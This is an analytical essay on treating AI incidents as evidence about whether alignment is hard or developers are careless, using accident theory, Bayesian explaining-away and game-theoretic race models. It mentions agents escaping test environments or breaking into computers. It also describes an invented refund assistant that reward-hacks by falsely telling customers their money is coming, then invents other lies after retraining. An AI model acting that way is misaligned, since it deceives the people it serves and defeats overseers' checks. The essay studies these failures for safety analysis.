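# AI incidents as evidence about developer practice and race pressure

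## What it means to trace an AI failure to its developer

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or departs seriously from what its developer intended. Incidents range from a chatbot misinforming a customer about a refund to a software agent breaking into a computer it had no permission to access. Afterwards, people usually ask whether the problem was hard or the work was careless, though both can be true of the same incident. Even a patient, well-funded company would have struggled with a hard problem, and more capable systems may cause worse trouble. If the work was careless, a better-run company could have avoided the harm with methods it already had, and the worry shifts from the technology to the people in charge of it.

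Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and misaligned behaviour departs from that intent. Technical difficulty is how hard it would be for a careful, well-resourced developer to make a system reliably do what is intended. Developer practice is how a company tests and monitors its systems, staffs its teams, escalates problems and decides on releases. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or check less because a competitor may build or release a system first.

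*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's narrower definition, in which an incident must lead to actual harm, for instance to health, infrastructure, legal rights or property. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is only a "hazard", or near miss. The wider definition is more useful for judging developers, because an agent's escape from its test environment is evidence about the company that built the environment, even if the agent damages nothing.

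### Why investigators distrust the single root cause

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticises inquiries that stop at this kind of cause. Investigators find the part that broke and the person closest to it, and the organisation then fixes the part, retrains or replaces the person, and believes it has solved the problem. The board held that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The organisational causes it lists include years of tight resources, schedule pressure, and a habit of relying on past success instead of testing.

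In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason argued that disasters in well-defended systems need several faults at once, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". If removing any one of five faults would have prevented an accident, there is no factual basis for calling one of them the cause. Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, calls attribution to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". Reason also cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body, which found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants, more than two per event. Reason estimated that the operators at the controls initiated only about 8 percent of them. Most of the rest came from maintenance work or managers' decisions.

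Accident investigators have a more workable notion, the contributing factor. *Investigation report terminology*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), defines this as something without which the accident would probably not have happened, or would have been less serious, or without which *another contributing factor* would probably not have existed. That last clause lets an investigator work backwards one link at a time, from a failed part to a missed inspection to a cut in staff. Inquiries that aim to assign responsibility generally test each factor against the accident itself, according to the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*. The choice of test matters for claims about race pressure, which is far back in the chain of causes. If each of three links has an 80 percent chance of being real, independently of the others, an investigator who works link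 by link accepts all three, even though the chance that all three are real is only about even.

There is no settled method for tracing an AI failure to its causes. Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked for "root cause analysis" of incidents without explaining how to do one. They propose a chain in which design choices such as training data predispose an agent to fail, circumstances such as a malicious web page trigger the failure, and the agent then misreads something or decides badly. The chain is useful, but it goes back only as far as design choices (training data, learning methods, standing instructions and surrounding software), one step short of the developer's decisions about staffing, testing and release dates.

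### Reason, Perrow and Vaughan

Reason is best known for picturing a hazardous system's layers of defence as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. Harm gets through when holes in many layers line up. In *Human error* (2000), Reason separates active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, from latent conditions, such as time pressure and understaffing, which designers and managers create and which may lie dormant for years. The theory predicts that an organisation's accidents will fall into recurrent patterns whoever is on shift, and that the organisation could find many of the underlying weaknesses beforehand if it looked. Reason acknowledged in 1990 that the idea was "far from being a workable theory", and he thought it would be worthless if people could identify latent failures only after the accident they helped to cause.

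The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that an organisation running a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have an accident however well it behaves. His original case was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where more than half the reactor core melted. *Accidents, Normal* traces it to four failures that the operators could easily have handled one at a time. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Perrow blames the system's complexity, which let small failures interact in ways no designer foresaw, and its tight coupling, which let trouble spread before anyone could step in. People who borrow the theory tend to forget how narrowly he applied it. He counts Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl as avoidable accidents caused by large mistakes by designers, managers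 and workers, and says that preventable failures vastly outnumber "normal" ones. A developer therefore cannot use the theory to excuse an accident just because its product is complicated. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) questions whether the theory fits even its original case.

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger because it looked like misconduct. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed on a cold morning, hours after engineers objected to the launch, and a presidential commission described managers who broke rules to keep to schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how, more than a year into her research, she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules. She concluded that the accident came from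 "mistake, not misconduct". NASA had accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more, until flying with damaged O-rings was routine, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Her theory predicts that standards will slip gradually even while staff follow the rules, and that new staff in the same structure will repeat the pattern. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recalls that her 1996 book ended by forecasting another accident. Columbia was later lost after years of foam strikes that managers had come to regard as acceptable. This supports her theory, but only weakly, because the forecast gave no date and the shuttle was so dangerous that another accident was fairly likely anyway.

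Suppose an AI company's monitoring software raised alarms for weeks and nobody acted. An investigator who had read Reason would look for the staffing decision that left nobody to read them. A follower of Perrow would ask whether anyone could make sense of the alarms before the failure, and a follower of Vaughan would ask how the team came to agree that they were harmless. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that an accident model's assumptions shape the investigation's procedure and, through it, the result. It helps to start from questions that do not presuppose any of these models.

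### Detect, contain, prevent

Call a check or protection a known safeguard if it existed and was affordable when the incident happened. "Hard or careless?" then breaks up into three questions that evidence can answer separately:

- Detection: would a known safeguard have exposed the fault before it did harm?
- Containment: would a known safeguard have stopped or limited the harm with the fault still present?
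- Prevention: would known training methods have produced a system without the fault?

Detection and containment are old concerns in safety work. Reason assumed that even the best-run organisations make bad decisions, and wanted them to ensure that the consequences "are detected and recovered". AI failures also raise the question of prevention, because developers train a model and then find out how it behaves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

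An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A company trains an assistant to handle refund requests and rewards it whenever a customer marks the conversation as resolved. Customers tend to do that when told their money is on its way, so the assistant learns to say so whether or not there is a refund. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. The company has a two-day test that compares the assistant's statements with payment records across 500 simulated conversations, but the team skips it to make a launch date. When they run it after customers complain, 40 of the 500 conversations contain a false claim.

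The company could clearly have detected the problem with a two-day test. It could also have contained it by letting only the payment system confirm refunds. Then the engineers try to train the behaviour away. They penalise false statements about refunds, and those nearly vanish, but the assistant starts falsely telling customers that a supervisor has approved their case. They penalise that too, and a third kind of false statement appears. In this story, nobody at the company or elsewhere knows a training method that reliably keeps an assistant truthful when a falsehood is rewarded, so the company could not have prevented the behaviour. The failure reflects both the company's carelessness and an unsolved technical problem. Running the test would have spared the customers, but the engineers would still have had an assistant they could not fix.

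The case would mean something different if the false claims had come from a mislabelled batch of training data and correcting the labels had removed them for good. The developer could then have prevented the failure, and the incident would offer almost no evidence that alignment is hard.

Even if a test would have detected the fault, it would have prevented the incident only if somebody had acted on the result. Launch cameras recorded foam hitting the space shuttle Columbia, and engineers asked for satellite images to assess the damage while the shuttle was still in orbit, but managers turned them down. A company that releases a system despite a bad test result has a different problem from one that never ran the test, and more testing will not fix the first company's problem.

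Outsiders can settle some of these questions more easily than others. Dated test records may be enough for detection. Judging containment requires the agent's activity logs and details of the tools it could use. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep this material for investigators, but voluntary public databases usually lack it. Prevention is the hardest to judge from outside, because the best evidence comes from trying to retrain the model, and usually only the developer can do that.

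### Rivals, revenue and incompetence

If a team did skip a known safeguard, there are at least three possible institutional causes, which people group together as "the race". One is haste caused by rivals. Another is ordinary pressure for products and revenue, which a company with no close competitor would also feel. The third is incompetence: nobody knew about the check, nobody was responsible for it, or somebody did it badly.

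*Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, argues that disasters happen even when competition is weak. Its examples include Challenger, Chernobyl and the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. The space race had largely faded by the time Challenger was lost in 1986, but NASA was still under production pressure. The presidential commission described an agency that budget cuts had forced to run like a business, with a punishing launch schedule. Sverdlovsk looks more like incompetence, since investigators found a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

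Reason explains why production tends to take priority over safety even without competitors. Spending on production brings fairly certain results and quick, pleasant feedback, while the return on safety spending is the absence of an accident that might not have happened anyway. Competition can worsen this imbalance without having caused it. Production pressure and competitive pressure also overlap. Perrow names global competition as one source of production pressure, and an engineer may experience competition only as a revenue target.

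Some evidence would still distinguish race pressure from revenue pressure and incompetence. The plainest sign of race pressure is a release date that the company moved forward after learning of a rival's launch, along with messages that give the rival as the reason for cutting a test. Evidence that the same company fully tested products with no close competitor would be stronger still. Under revenue pressure, the deadline follows a contract, a conference or a funding round, and it doesn't change when a rival's launch is delayed. A skipped check suggests incompetence if the team had no deadline, or if it got an extra month and still did not run the check. OpenAI researchers once flipped the sign of a training reward during a code cleanup, a mistake that can happen without any competitor, and a night of training produced a model that wrote hateful and sexually explicit text.

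Hurry alone is weak evidence of race pressure. James Reason points out that undue time pressure can come from poor scheduling or inadequate procedures, so a team working past midnight may be responding to a competitor or just to bad planning. A lack of incriminating documents is also weak evidence that race pressure was absent. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, discusses the "amoral calculator" model of business misconduct, in which decision-makers weigh the costs of a violation against its benefits. Race pressure that worked this way might leave a written record. If it worked as the Challenger O-ring problem did, each shortened test would become the normal length for the next one, and staff could sincerely deny having compromised on testing. Test durations over several years would be better evidence than anyone's recollection.

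### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. Asking "would a safeguard have caught this?" encourages this bias. *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), an essay on software outages, adds that thinking "we should have known better" makes the cause look simpler than it was.

Three Mile Island shows how hard it can be to judge a developer's responsibility for an accident. In September 1977, operators at a similar plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling water too early. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactors, proposed warning every plant with the same equipment, but their memo stalled between departments. In March 1979 the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake, and only then did the company send the warning. It looks as if the company neglected a known and inexpensive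 safeguard. Perrow argues in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the office with the memo had more pressing work, that utilities were filing some 2,000 event reports a year with the regulator, and that "Only in retrospect had they assigned the wrong priority." This is too generous, because the memo described something that had already happened on closely similar equipment, and its backers pressed for an answer for months. But he is right that a fair judgement has to consider the other warnings the office faced, including those that came to nothing.

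Official inspectors can also judge a plant differently after an accident. Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that US safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. The same agency returned afterwards, called the plant an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company.

One defence is to rely on documents from before the event and read them by the rules then in force, as Vaughan did in studying NASA. Another is to look for the same practice where nothing went wrong. Perrow complains that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody visits the plants that had both and ran without trouble. The same gap exists in AI, because a company that skips a test and has no failure has no reason to disclose it. Outsiders therefore hear mostly about skipped tests that preceded a failure.

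## How one incident bears on two questions at once

Even a well-documented incident can mislead people who expect a single explanation. *contra collier on iabied* is an online argument about Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose thesis is that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. One participant said past failures might imply future ones either because the people were incompetent or because the problem is hard, and firmly favoured the second explanation. The writer of one reply disagreed, and could think of many cases of people dismissing worrying AI behaviour but few where developers failed because the work was technically too hard. Another participant raised reward hacking, which companies had known about in models such as OpenAI's o3 but had not managed to fix before release. The answer was that companies could solve it if they made it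 a priority.

Both sides could be right about reward hacking, but people struggle to accept two explanations at once. Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado (2018), in *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, showed that people tend to think evidence supports neither of two explanations when both predict it equally well. That is correct only if exactly one of the explanations must be true. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth*, the researchers told 49 people that a chemical test had a 94 percent chance of coming back positive if a suspect had handled explosives, and the same chance if she had handled playing cards. A positive result therefore supports both explanations, but participants recognised this in only 40 percent of trials. About as often, they answered that they could not tell.

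### Two unknowns

A small model shows how one incident can support both explanations. The problem is either hard or easy, and the developer is either careful or careless. Before the incident, an observer gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and treats difficulty and practice as independent, so that learning about one would not change the observer's opinion of the other. The chance of an incident depends on both:

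| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Careless developer | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The important pattern is that a developer's carelessness and a problem's difficulty each make an incident more likely, regardless of the other.

Then an incident happens. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

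P(hard | incident) = P(incident | hard) × P(hard) ÷ P(incident)

The vertical bar means "given". Each of the four combinations in the table starts with a probability of 0.25, so the overall chance of an incident is 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.70), or 0.3875. The chance of an incident and a hard problem together is 0.25 × (0.30 + 0.70), or 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.3875 gives a probability of 0.645 that the problem is hard, given an incident. The same calculation for the careless row gives a probability of 0.774 that the developer was careless.

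Both probabilities have risen from 0.5. They can add up to more than 1, as they do here, because both claims can be true. The most likely of the four combinations is now that the developer is careless and the problem is hard, with a probability of 0.45.

### Explaining away

Next, an investigation confirms that the developer was careless. Only the bottom row of the table still applies, and the probability of a hard problem becomes 0.70 ÷ (0.50 + 0.70), or 0.583. If the investigation had confirmed that the developer was careful, the probability would have risen to 0.30 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30), or 0.857.

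The drop from 0.645 to 0.583 is an instance of explaining away. *Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) describes this as a common pattern of reasoning in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke others. Further evidence can undo it. In an example from *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013), Harry starts sneezing in a stranger's house and wonders whether he is catching a cold. He sees paw prints, suspects that a cat has set off his allergy, and thinks a cold less likely. Then he hears a dog bark next door. The dog would account for the paw prints, so a cold becomes more likely again. Similarly, an AI investigator might find no record of a safety test, suspect that the team skipped it, and then learn that the company had lost a month of records, which could account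 for the missing one.

In the worked example, explaining away reverses less than half of the increase in the probability of a hard problem that the incident produced. Confirming carelessness lowers that probability to 0.583, still above the initial 0.5, because a careless developer fails more often on hard problems than on easy ones. It would return to 0.5 only if a careless developer failed equally often on both. For example, if both entries in the careless row were 0.70, the probability of a hard problem would be 0.70 ÷ 1.40 = 0.5. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, give the extreme case, in which the confirmed cause guarantees the effect and the other causes return to their starting probabilities.

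Some incidents would have been almost as likely if alignment were easy. The flipped reward sign at OpenAI, for example, would have produced a bad model however easy alignment was. But dismissing an incident as "just carelessness" means claiming that it would have been as likely with an easy problem, and that claim needs an argument. The summary line of O'Brien's opinion piece *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (2026) states that recent AI breakouts "reveal evaluation flaws, not rogue models". A flawed test environment explains why containment failed, but it leaves open whether training could have prevented the attempt. People in laboratory studies tend to make the opposite mistake. They usually explain away less than the probabilities warrant, as Cruz and colleagues note.

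Learning that a developer was careless can even make it *more* likely that the problem was hard. Henrion and Druzdzel worked out exactly when this happens for two independent causes of an event that has occurred. The condition compares two products. The first is the chance of an incident when both causes are present times the chance when neither is, here 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. The second multiplies the two chances with only one cause present, here 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. Explaining away occurs when the first product is smaller, as it is in this table. When the first is larger, confirming one cause raises the probability of the other. In their example, a fire needs both flammable material and an ignition source, so if there is smoke and somebody finds the flammable material, an ignition source becomes more likely.

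In Reason's Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when several defences fail together. Similarly, an AI agent might rarely do damage unless its developer could not train out a bad tendency and had also left the monitoring switched off. Suppose these two faults are independent, each has a prior probability of 0.5, and the chance of an incident is 0.05 with neither fault, 0.10 with either one alone, and 0.70 with both. After an incident, the probability that the developer could not train out the tendency is 0.842, and confirming that the monitoring was off raises it to 0.875. What carelessness implies about the difficulty of the training problem therefore depends on whether the careless act was enough to cause the incident by itself or only let through a fault that was already there.

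An investigator's verdict is also weaker evidence than a confirmed fact, not least because of hindsight bias. With the numbers in the original table, if an investigator finds fault with 90 percent of the careless developers that have an incident, but also with 40 percent of the careful ones, a finding of carelessness lowers the probability of a hard problem only to 0.61.

An attempted repair can be better evidence of a problem's difficulty than the incident itself. The careless developer of the refund assistant, for example, could not train the false statements away. Suppose a serious attempt at retraining fails 10 percent of the time on easy problems and 70 percent of the time on hard ones. The incident at a careless developer had multiplied the odds of a hard problem by only 1.4 (0.70 ÷ 0.50), but the failed retraining multiplies them by seven, which raises the probability of a hard problem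 to 0.91. If the retraining had worked, that probability would have fallen to 0.32. The participants in the argument over Collier's review were therefore right to care about which failures companies had later managed to fix.

### From one incident to a forecast

The incident also changes what to expect from the same developer later. Suppose the developer will take on a harder problem, on which a careful developer would fail with probability 0.2 and a careless one with probability 0.6. Before the incident, with each kind of developer equally likely, the forecast probability of failure is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.40. After the incident, the probability that the developer is careless is 0.774, and the forecast rises to 0.226 × 0.2 + 0.774 × 0.6, or 0.51.

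If an investigation then confirms carelessness, the forecast rises again, to 0.60, while the probability that the original problem was hard falls to 0.583. This finding is bad news for anyone who expects the same company to build something more dangerous, though people may hear it as good news because the technology now looks somewhat less to blame.

The forecast assumes that a developer who was careless on today's problem will be careless on the later one. If practice on the two problems were unrelated, the incident would leave the forecast at 0.40. The calculation also leaves out any link between the difficulty of the two problems. A developer whom investigators cleared of carelessness gets a forecast of 0.2, although its incident is the strongest sign in the example that today's problem is hard. If difficulty carries over from one generation of systems to the next, 0.2 is too low.

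### When difficulty and practice go together

Difficulty and practice may be related. Thorough checks on a hard problem take longer, so a team with a fixed deadline is more likely to cut them short. Race pressure could also link the two, by pushing a company both to attempt more capable systems before it knows how to control them and to test those systems less. On the other hand, a company might put its best people on the problems it knows are hard and be careless with those it thinks are easy.

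Cruz and colleagues point out that a strong enough positive link can reverse explaining away. They imagine two kinds of mosquito that rarely bite but almost always bite together, so that a bite from one makes a bite from the other more likely. The direction of the link also matters in the AI example. If developers are careless on 70 percent of hard problems and 30 percent of easy ones, an incident raises the probability of a hard problem to 0.758, and confirming carelessness raises it slightly further, to 0.766. If the percentages are reversed, the probability after an incident is 0.535, and confirming carelessness lowers it to 0.375, well below the starting point. Two observers could therefore agree on every entry in the table and every fact about the incident, yet draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether developers are more careless on hard problems or easy ones.

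### Several incidents with one cause

Three incidents are stronger evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose three companies, each with its own unknown practice, all have an incident while working on the same kind of problem. A company of unknown practice has a 0.50 chance of an incident on a hard problem (the average of 0.30 and 0.70) and a 0.275 chance on an easy one, so each incident multiplies the odds that the problem is hard by about 1.8. Three incidents multiply those odds by about six, which raises the probability of a hard problem to 0.86. But if one mistake by a shared supplier caused all three, they count for little more than one incident, and the probability should stay near 0.645.

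*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes incidents at three companies that reportedly used one vendor for security testing. Because of that shared vendor, the incidents are probably not three independent signs that models are hard to contain. They are probably not independent signs of carelessness either, although each company was responsible for checking the vendor it hired.

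### Incidents that outsiders never hear about

The calculations so far assume that the observer hears about every incident, but outsiders hear about very few. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an incident and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, which has to fit its scope. Biases at these stages multiply. If one kind of incident has an 80 percent chance of passing each filter and another has a 60 percent chance, about 26 percent of the first kind reach the database but only 5 percent of the second.

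Incident databases overrepresent large companies and English-speaking ones because they rely on media coverage, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that reports increase when AI is in the news, and that incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It adds that companies' own disclosures depend on how much they invest in detection.

That dependence on detection can reverse the inference about practice. If careful developers notice and disclose 80 percent of their incidents and careless ones only 20 percent, then with the original table, a *publicly reported* incident lowers the observer's probability of carelessness from 0.5 to 0.46. The forecast for the later problem falls from 0.40 to 0.38. The probability of a hard problem rises to 0.73, because a disclosed incident probably came from a careful developer.

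Incident reports from hospital staff often reflect a hospital's reporting culture more than its record of unsafe care, according to *Getting the whole story*. Regulators in England have nonetheless used such reports to assess hospitals' safety, as Howell, Burns and colleagues note in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015). An AI regulator that ranked companies by the number of incidents they disclosed could punish the companies that search hardest for incidents.

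Even a database of every incident would have the gap Perrow complained about, since it would leave out the projects that went well. In the original example, careful developers do not choose harder problems than careless ones, but hard problems account for 86 percent of careful developers' incidents and 58 percent of careless developers' incidents. The share is higher for careful developers because they have few incidents on easy problems. Somebody who studied only the incidents might wrongly conclude that careful developers choose harder problems.

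### Quiet records

If a careless developer has no incident, that is also evidence about how hard alignment is. A careless developer has a 0.50 chance of avoiding an incident if alignment is easy and a 0.30 chance if it is hard, so the probability that it is hard falls to 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 0.375. If a careful developer has no incident, the probability falls less, to 0.42. Anyone who treats careless companies' failures as evidence that alignment is hard should therefore treat their incident-free releases as evidence that it is easier.

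If outsiders already know that the company was careless, such a record does not improve its reputation, and the forecast for its next, harder problem is still 0.60. NASA's managers made a similar mistake about foam strikes. The flights that survived them were some evidence that the shuttle could withstand foam, but not that NASA was assessing the risk properly.

A lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence when a company would not have noticed or disclosed one. If a careless developer reports only 20 percent of its incidents, hearing of none lowers the probability of a hard problem from 0.5 to 0.49.

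## Models and experiments on whether racing reduces safety

Outsiders hear of too few incidents to tell from these alone whether competition makes developers careless. Game theorists instead specify what each developer wants and can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing only its own. If developers cut safety in equilibrium, race pressure can produce carelessness even among people who understand the danger.

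### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

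Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose they all choose safety s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing by s × e on average, so the cut brings a benefit of ε × s × e ÷ μ. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is one race in n, so the cost is ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting when the benefit and the cost are equal:

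s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take complete precautions. Adding teams lowers safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI riskier.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, divided by e. That is the most safety the leader can afford before the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. With μ = 1, the formulas for the three cases give these probabilities of disaster:

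| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Information increases it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, takes risks that it would not take without that knowledge. More teams usually increase the risk, but with μ = 5, enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

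In all three cases the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took complete precautions. Skipping precautions therefore makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it. The teams skip them anyway, because a strong team could lose to a weaker one if it alone took more precautions.

Complete precautions always work in this model, so it contains no unsolved technical problem. Safety is difficult only in that precautions set a team back in the race. When μ is low, this setback is large compared with the differences in capability between teams, so teams choose less safety. The model therefore predicts that developers will be most careless where safety is hardest to achieve. If so, confirming that a developer was careless need not make it any less likely that the safety problem was hard.

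### When it pays to hold back

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describes AI safety as a collective action problem in which companies may all do better if they all take care, yet each may gain by taking less. It argues that a self-interested company has more reason to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to do the same, would lose little by being cautious alone, would gain a lot from mutual caution, and would gain little by exploiting a cautious rival. The company also has more reason to cooperate if a race in which nobody is cautious would be bad for everyone, itself included.

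OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of that research, lists four ways to encourage cooperation, including more transparency. This is compatible with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, because his teams choose only once, so all they can learn is that a rival is close. Companies that choose repeatedly can also use information to check that a rival is keeping an agreement.

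*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. It argues that a decision to race makes the opponent more likely to race too, so a player cannot treat the opponent's choice as fixed when making its own.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

Several economists published formal models of this problem in 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls and that is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's.

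The equilibrium depends on how large the risk is. In one example, racing means advancing 0.5 units faster than safety knowledge, and a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's. When both firms race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5, than when both keep pace with safety. If the disaster rate along the racing path is below 0.5, both firms would rather race. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more profit growth, 0.5 × 2, or 1. If the disaster rate is above 1, slowing down is still worthwhile, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

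Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither would slow down against a rival that always races. Racing and restraint are then both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a disaster rate of 0.9. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races, earns 0.3396 in their units. If it races from the start, it earns 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more, so it keeps racing.

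If this model is right, a company that rushes when failures do it little harm might still slow down when a failure could destroy its business. Rushed chatbot releases today would then be weak evidence of how companies would behave in a more dangerous race. However, the firms in the model know exactly how large the risk is, and in the basic version they can see each other's progress. When each firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, a cheater can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, restraint then survives only if the rival notices soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

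In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that a firm that stops cannot start again, and that the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from using what exists. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and follow. If they find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens when each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that would never stop. Better monitoring can also make firms less willing to stop first, since a firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that news.

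Some company leaders describe their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. These statements fit the case in which both firms want to slow down together, but the leaders could have made them without meaning them.

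### How many firms, and how much of the hurry comes from the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms in an industry affects the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. The key assumption is that each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, and the AGI it builds is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

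When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it also raises the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical level. With only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

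Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from racing. The model follows three companies from the point where AI can automate the engineering of new AI systems to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get there, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

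In Gan's model, three things push companies to go faster. They are impatient, discounting future rewards by 0.25 percent a month. Each also counts only a third of the danger it adds, because its two rivals bear the rest, and this triples the effect of impatience to 0.75 percent a month. Arriving first also improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize. In the racing equilibrium, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month in the same units. A company forgoes that reduction only if speed is worth as much to it, so competition for the prize has to supply about nine-tenths of the incentive to go faster.

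When Gan removes the contest for the prize before the other cause, more than 90 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. That share depends on the order in which the causes are removed, and it averages 65 percent over both orders. The average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75 percent.

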